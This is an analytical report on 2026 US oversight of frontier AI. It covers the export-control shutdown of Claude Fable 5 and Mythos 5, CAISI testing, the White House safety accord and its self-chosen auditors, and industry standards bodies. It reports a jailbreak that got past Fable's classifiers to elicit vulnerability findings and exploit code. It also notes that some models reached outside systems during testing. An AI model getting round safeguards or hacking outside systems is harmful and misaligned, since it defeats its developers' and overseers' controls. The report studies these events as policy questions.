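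The center is also short of money. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) put its operating budget at $15 million in July, more than the Associated Press's figure. It cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the center needs $84 million a year, more than five times as much, to do its work under Trump's AI strategy. Hiring is hard too. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

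CAISI has good access to models. Its newest agreements with developers allow it to test in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). For GPT-5.6, it could also question OpenAI's experts in person. Their help probably sped up the work, but a small team that relies on a developer's staff may find it harder to notice what the developer has missed.

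The effect of a weak testing center depends on whether developers must wait for its results. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), another think tank, examined a proposal to make CAISI's tests mandatory before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to test every frontier release on time. The institute thought that government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing while there are only about five frontier companies. Officials set no public deadline for the GPT-5.6 review. If CAISI falls behind in a review like that, either the company has to keep waiting or officials have to drop their objection before testing is finished.

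## Federal order: the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After Anthropic turned down a request to withdraw a model, the Commerce Department issued an order that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Congress had never given the government the power to recall AI models, but the Commerce Secretary had that power in practice for nearly three weeks. Two weeks after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

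### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that lets trusted organizations find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government was among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

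Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". The two then quarrelled over the earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved 111 organizations for access, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off access when asked, according to a source close to it. The White House says it first threatened export controls at that point, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026).

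Two days after Fable's launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past a safeguard. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic. Jassy brought it up on a call about another subject, and the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

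On Friday, June 12, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department reportedly set a 90-minute deadline. Accounts differ on how much warning the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable's export a security threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarizes reporting by Politico, gives the officials' account that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily.

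Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and immediately required Anthropic to have a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to block only foreign nationals. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that people sign up for AI services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed online.

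Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. They resumed with Tom Brown, a co-founder, among the company's negotiators. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept his distance and that this helped reduce friction.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and it returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over when its other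 Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so officials evidently kept some say over access after the license requirement ended.

### How a letter could recall a model

American export law covers technical information as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but not engineers on work visas, so the order locked out some of the people at Anthropic who might have fixed the problem.

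The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could act without writing a general rule by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. The bureau has often used such letters, which it does not publish, to stop chip makers from selling to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this order was unprecedented, although the tool was familiar.

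Lutnick explained very little in the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. He cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that he cited the regulation, because the order applied to foreigners from every country and he did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models. Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern and only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

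On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. They asked whether the department had skipped legally required public notice and interagency consultation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, partly answered at a hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that an order issued by this kind of letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

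It is doubtful that the order was fully lawful, because it is unclear whether somebody who types a question into Fable and reads the reply has received an export. That person never sees the model's weights or source code. *Harvard Law Review* explains that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. The deemed export rule also exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

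The government could argue that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice, called distillation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that the government could also treat dangerous answers themselves as controlled information. He considers the legal framework plausible but points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members doubted that existing law covered it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

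The case for export controls is strongest for the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never have access to them, so an order limited to the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but left Fable available to the public.

Anthropic had no quick appeal to anyone outside the department. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* describes two forms of relief under the letter: Anthropic could apply for licenses through the bureau's website, or the bureau could revise or rescind the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review license applications, so an application could have involved more agencies than the order had.

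The remaining option was to challenge the order in court, and one customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export control law allowed, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, which was integral to its product. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit did not settle whether the order was lawful.

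### The dispute over the safeguard

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so a trick that gets past them may not produce anything that would help an attacker.

Anthropic argues that Amazon's researchers got only that far. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify a number of software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

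Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable now refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The officials believed that Anthropic would not act on a credible warning. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model. In his view, the company put a consumer product ahead of safety. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says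 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability. Kessler denied that the decision rested on Jassy's phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Officials had a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards made Fable an exception. Amazon got past one of those safeguards within two days. Officials could not know that Friday whether the next bypass would be as harmless, and an attacker might have found a worse one while they waited for proof. After the quarrel over the Mythos list, they also had reason to doubt that Anthropic would tell them everything.

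Anthropic has better evidence than the government about what Amazon had found. It named the models it compared, and nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The government has published nothing comparable. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern.

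CAISI could probably settle part of the argument. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for that assessment. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards. Both could be true if CAISI reached its favorable view only after the shutdown, or if strong safeguards still left a risk that officials would not accept. Anthropic has given the only public account of CAISI's opinion, and that same month White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models.

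Officials reportedly first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. They settled for a set of promises and a filter against one technique.

### The commitments and the severity scale

Anthropic published four commitments to the government on June 30, some of them extensions of work it was already doing:

- **Early access:** for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
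- **Information sharing:** the company will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds so that the government can test them.
- **Joint research:** it will provide dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard:** it will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation.

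In Lutnick's shorter summary, reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Neither version gives the government a right to refuse a release. But Lutnick had written on June 26 that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining what "releases" meant.

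The June dispute was partly about how severe a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic proposed a four-criterion scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
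| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

A shared scale would let officials and developers discuss a jailbreak's severity more precisely than by calling it "narrow" or "grave". But the first criterion favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because the Amazon finding would score low if weaker models could match it. The proposal also leaves open who assigns the scores when a company and the government disagree. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Officials had asked it to withdraw a model, but it does not specify a score at which it would do so.

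### If either side had refused

Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic gave way only when Lutnick raised the prospect of criminal and civil penalties in his letter.

Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it could have checked its users' nationality, but building a system to do that would have taken time. It could also have sued, using Legion's arguments, and might well have won on at least part of the order. But a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the shutdown, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. It had also filed confidentially to list its shares, which made it a bad time for an open-ended conflict with the government. Negotiation was probably the fastest way to restore access to the models.

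Anthropic could not have forced Lutnick to lift the controls by any deadline if he had refused. The pressure on him was mostly political and economic. Security experts complained that the order took the best tools away from defenders, allies were angry, and a long ban might have reduced confidence in American AI companies generally. A long ban would also have given a judge time to rule on the order. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, which avoided the risk of a ruling that took away its power to impose such controls.

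Kessler has made clear that his bureau can still restrict a model, telling Congress that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" if a developer ignores the officially voluntary process in the June 2 executive order. That makes it much harder for the next developer to treat a request as optional.

Export controls have odd gaps as a way to recall a model, though. They worked against Fable because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers. They would do little against an open model, partly because the export rules exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. The order did not prevent Anthropic's American employees from using either model inside the company. A developer that knew its customers' nationalities could also have kept selling a supposedly dangerous model to any American.

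### Who answered for the shutdown

The order mainly hurt Anthropic and its customers. The company lost the use of its best product during close competition, and businesses that had built Fable into their software had to replace it immediately. Anthropic apologized to its customers while insisting that the order was a misunderstanding.

Users abroad had even less recourse. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing a model that "got switched off by a foreign government". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, thinks the damage to customers' trust will outlast the controls, since even some American companies now want a fallback. Many are considering open models, the most capable of which are Chinese.

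Lutnick signed the letter, and Kessler had to defend it before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. The hearing provided at least some of the accountability Bovens describes. Members of both parties questioned Kessler, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Congress could also penalize the bureau by refusing its request to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But Kessler did not tell the members what the government's evaluation of Fable had found, so they could hardly judge whether the shutdown was justified.

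Anthropic objected to the procedure. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived.

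## The White House accord: company-appointed auditors and board committees

On September 29, 2026, three and a half months after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have board committees oversee the work. This approach is much gentler than the Commerce Department's action. The accord gives nobody a new power to stop a release, and each company picks the auditor that will judge its controls.

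### Six signatures and four layers

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company while Sam Altman was busy with its developer conference. Trump also signed, but only the companies make commitments in the text.

Meta, one of those companies, drafted the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump, and Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

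Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Both companies train their own models and sell access to other developers' models, so their absence is a noticeable gap in the accord's coverage.

The text takes up a single page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms almost clause by clause. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

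- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team with the authority to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
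- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the staff and auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which would overlap with the work of the planned industry-funded standards bodies.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, unlike many release rules. The clause about hacking is a response to recent events. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

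The accord sets no capability thresholds and no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer could therefore pass with weak controls that work as designed.

Deutscher points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee, Alphabet's board has a risk committee of independent directors, and an outside firm reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

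The board committee would be a bigger change at xAI, whose framework gives its parent company's board no role, but the committee's independence there would be doubtful. American companies usually consider a director independent if the director has no job at the company or significant business with it, but such a director may still depend on the person whose votes put them on the board. Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta have the votes to replace committee members who become inconvenient, and the accord does not address this.

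### A "morally binding" promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation, suggested that outside inspection would be difficult because the models are so complex.

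The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Some bills in Congress would make audits compulsory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with David Sacks, who treated it as a finished achievement. Zuckerberg also called it a start.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had people whose job was to notice such problems. The accord would give such a team more standing but does not protect its members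 if they tell the chief executive something unwelcome.

A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. Investors could sue a listed company that falsely claimed to comply. Either case would be hard to win, because the promises are so general that it would be difficult to convince a court that a company had broken them.

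### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), the group will coordinate federal AI policy, consult companies, consumers and religious organizations, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

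The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force began by commissioning a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

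Neither report mentions a power to approve a model, demand a company's documents or punish a breach of the accord. The task force can advise the president and call companies to meetings. A company that ignored it would also be ignoring its leaders, who have more power in their own jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June executive order. Ferguson's agency can sue, and Michael's department is a major customer that has already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

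The task force's chair and vice chairs all come from outside the Commerce Department, even though Commerce houses CAISI, the government's testing center, and issued the order against Fable 5. The task force may therefore have to ask another department whenever it wants a model tested or restricted.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

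| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | If possible, have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

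According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards, but each company only "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary.

Under the accord's deadlines, a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee is then supposed to review compliance when the auditor has had only a few weeks to work, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. At their first meetings, directors will probably have to rely on management's description of its own controls.

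Even so, the dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day it should be possible to find out whether each company has an auditor and a roadmap, though judging the quality of either will be much harder.

### Four missing rules

The companies have not said who approves the choice of auditor. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted just after the signing that the accord names no auditors, and the December statement named none either. The statement also set no qualifications for auditors, so a company could hire a specialist AI evaluator, a large accounting firm or a consultancy that already does other work for it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter in requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the outside reviewers of a Risk Report.

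There is no rule on what the auditor may see. To check controls during training, an auditor would need access to unfinished models, records of what AI agents did inside the company, and staff who can speak freely. If it saw only written policies and a list of completed checks, it could confirm that the controls existed but not that they worked. Even if the auditor has good access, the public may learn little of what it finds, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings showed.

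The accord also does not require anyone to publish the findings. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the task force, CAISI, customers and investors have no stated right to receive them. Some details should stay secret, because a list of gaps in a company's monitoring would help attackers. A short public opinion on whether the controls had passed would carry much less risk.

The last gap is that a company does not have to delay a release after a bad audit result. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but there is no deadline for doing so. An auditor could report in March that a model's monitoring had failed, and the company could launch the model in April while it worked on a repair. The committee might object, but it would need to persuade the full board or the chief executive to stop the launch. OpenAI is an exception because a separate agreement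 already gives a committee there the power to halt a release.

In Bovens' terms, the board committee could be a forum for accountability, because it can question managers, and directors can impose consequences on them. The public and the government would have to trust that the committee had held managers to account.

### When a company pays its own auditor

An auditor wants the client to hire it again. A harsh report may lose it next year's contract and deter other potential clients, while a lenient one does it little harm unless somebody later discovers the truth. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt can favor the client by choosing an easier test, accepting a manager's explanation or describing a serious failure as an area for improvement.

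Companies also pay their financial auditors, but with more safeguards. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made independent directors at listed companies responsible for hiring the auditor and set up a public oversight board to inspect auditors' work. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that the client did not write, and they publish an opinion. Clayton knows this system well from having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the oversight board. The AI accord has a similar auditor and board committee, but it has no shared standards, no published audit opinion and no one to inspect the auditors' work.

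Some of the best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year randomized experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Many plants had to have an annual environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported the readings to the regulator.

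The economists worked with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 of them under the usual system and put 233 under a new one with several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technical teams went back to a random sample of plants and took the same measurements again.
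- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

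Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new one, where their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant and someone might check their work. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate improvement, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters.

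| | Gujarat's usual system | The experiment | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company |
| What the auditor checks against | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | The company's own controls |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody routinely | Independent technical teams | Nobody specified |
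| Who receives the report | The regulator | The regulator | The company's board committee |

In every row, the accord is as weak as Gujarat's usual system or weaker. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust clean reports from auditors chosen by the companies they audit, but its numbers do not apply to AI.

Gujarat's auditors were mostly obscure local firms doing routine work, and nobody was likely to notice a false reading. There are only a few qualified AI evaluators, and some depend heavily on their reputation for independence. If a model caused a serious incident soon after passing an audit, journalists and investors would ask who had approved its controls, which should make outright falsehoods less common.

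Other differences make the problem worse for AI. A second team can check a pollution reading with the same equipment, but no comparable measurement shows whether a monitoring system would catch a model that was trying to evade it. Honest experts may disagree about that, so a lenient auditor can easily defend its judgement. An AI company also controls access to its models. It can punish a critical auditor by dropping it, and a replacement would need time to learn how the company's systems work.

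The reforms would also be hard to copy in full. Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, and AI companies would resist giving their most valuable secrets to a randomly chosen firm. It would be easier to have each company pay a fee into a central fund and let someone else hire the auditors. CAISI or a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests. The economists introduced most of their changes together, so their results don't show which of these reforms would help most or whether one alone would be enough.

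Gujarat's plants also had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator received the results and could order a plant to close. Under the accord, even an honest auditor would report to directors of the company that hired it. Better audits might give those directors better information, but the directors could still do nothing.

### The cryptography request

While the task force was collecting voluntary promises about safety controls, the NSA reportedly made a more specific request to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had asked them some weeks earlier to stop their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times published the story on December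 3, citing unnamed sources.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

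In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies neither confirmed nor denied the request. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They added that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers.

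The statement reads partly like an argument against a pause. The companies defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and began adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. They may have accepted some limits on the research while objecting to a complete halt.

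On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed earlier reports that it had asked for a pause. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an agency could ask two companies to stop one sensitive line of work and still truthfully deny that it was slowing AI in general.

If the reports are right, the NSA's request went further than the White House's June request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6, because the NSA asked companies to pause research, not just a product release. The public could see when GPT-5.6 was released, but a research pause has no launch date, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company complied, for how long, or what it gave up. The June executive order does not give the NSA the power to halt research, but the companies had seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic after the company refused a request.

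Secrecy was easier to justify here than for GPT-5.6, since even a public explanation might have shown foreign governments where to look. The NSA also has far more expertise in code-breaking than any other agency. But the secrecy makes it hard for anyone to question the agency's judgement, including the researchers who think a pause would leave defenders worse off.

VandeHei also claims, more broadly, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names neither the models nor his sources. Some may be cases that are already public, such as GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. If there are others, the government has considerably more power over releases than the accord or the June order suggests. Clayton, who chairs the task force asking companies to police themselves, also oversees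 the NSA.

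## Industry-funded bodies: the Hassabis and Treasury plans and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Under the White House accord, each company hires an auditor to check controls the company chose. An industry-funded body would instead set common rules for all frontier developers, and might also test their models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration, but it stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, reportedly without government oversight.

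All three plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can put a brokerage firm out of business only because federal law requires brokerage firms to belong to it, whereas no law requires AI developers to join such a body.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The firms fund it, mostly through fees, and it receives no taxpayer money. The Securities Exchange Act generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to join a self-regulatory association registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and for most firms FINRA is the only one available.

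FINRA's staff draft its rules and its board adopts them, but a new rule usually needs the SEC's approval before it takes effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records. If they find a violation, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

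The law makes membership compulsory, so a firm facing a large fine can't resign and keep trading, and an expelled firm loses its business with the public. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a detailed proposal for an AI version, notes that Congress has used the same design for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. The public majority should make it harder for firms to soften the rules that bind them, but critics think firms still do so. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement head, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional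 multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules.

FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" to warn off investors, it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Labeling none is hard to defend, even though SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes and so may be quicker than most to see misconduct.

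Industry funding is less clearly to blame. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. The SEC, a government agency, missed the same fraud despite repeated warnings. The jurisdiction problem is probably the more useful lesson for AI, because a body that examines only releases would miss internal use of models.

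### The Hassabis plan

Hassabis published his plan on July 14, a few weeks after the government took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He told Axios that those events were "a bit of a wake-up call". Google had already proposed a FINRA-style body in a June white paper, according to Thomas, but Hassabis's essay got far more attention.

The new body would classify a model as frontier if it scored highly enough on benchmarks that the body would keep updating. Hassabis writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the classification could apply to any country's models, including those with downloadable weights. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

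Developers would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before releasing a frontier model in the United States.

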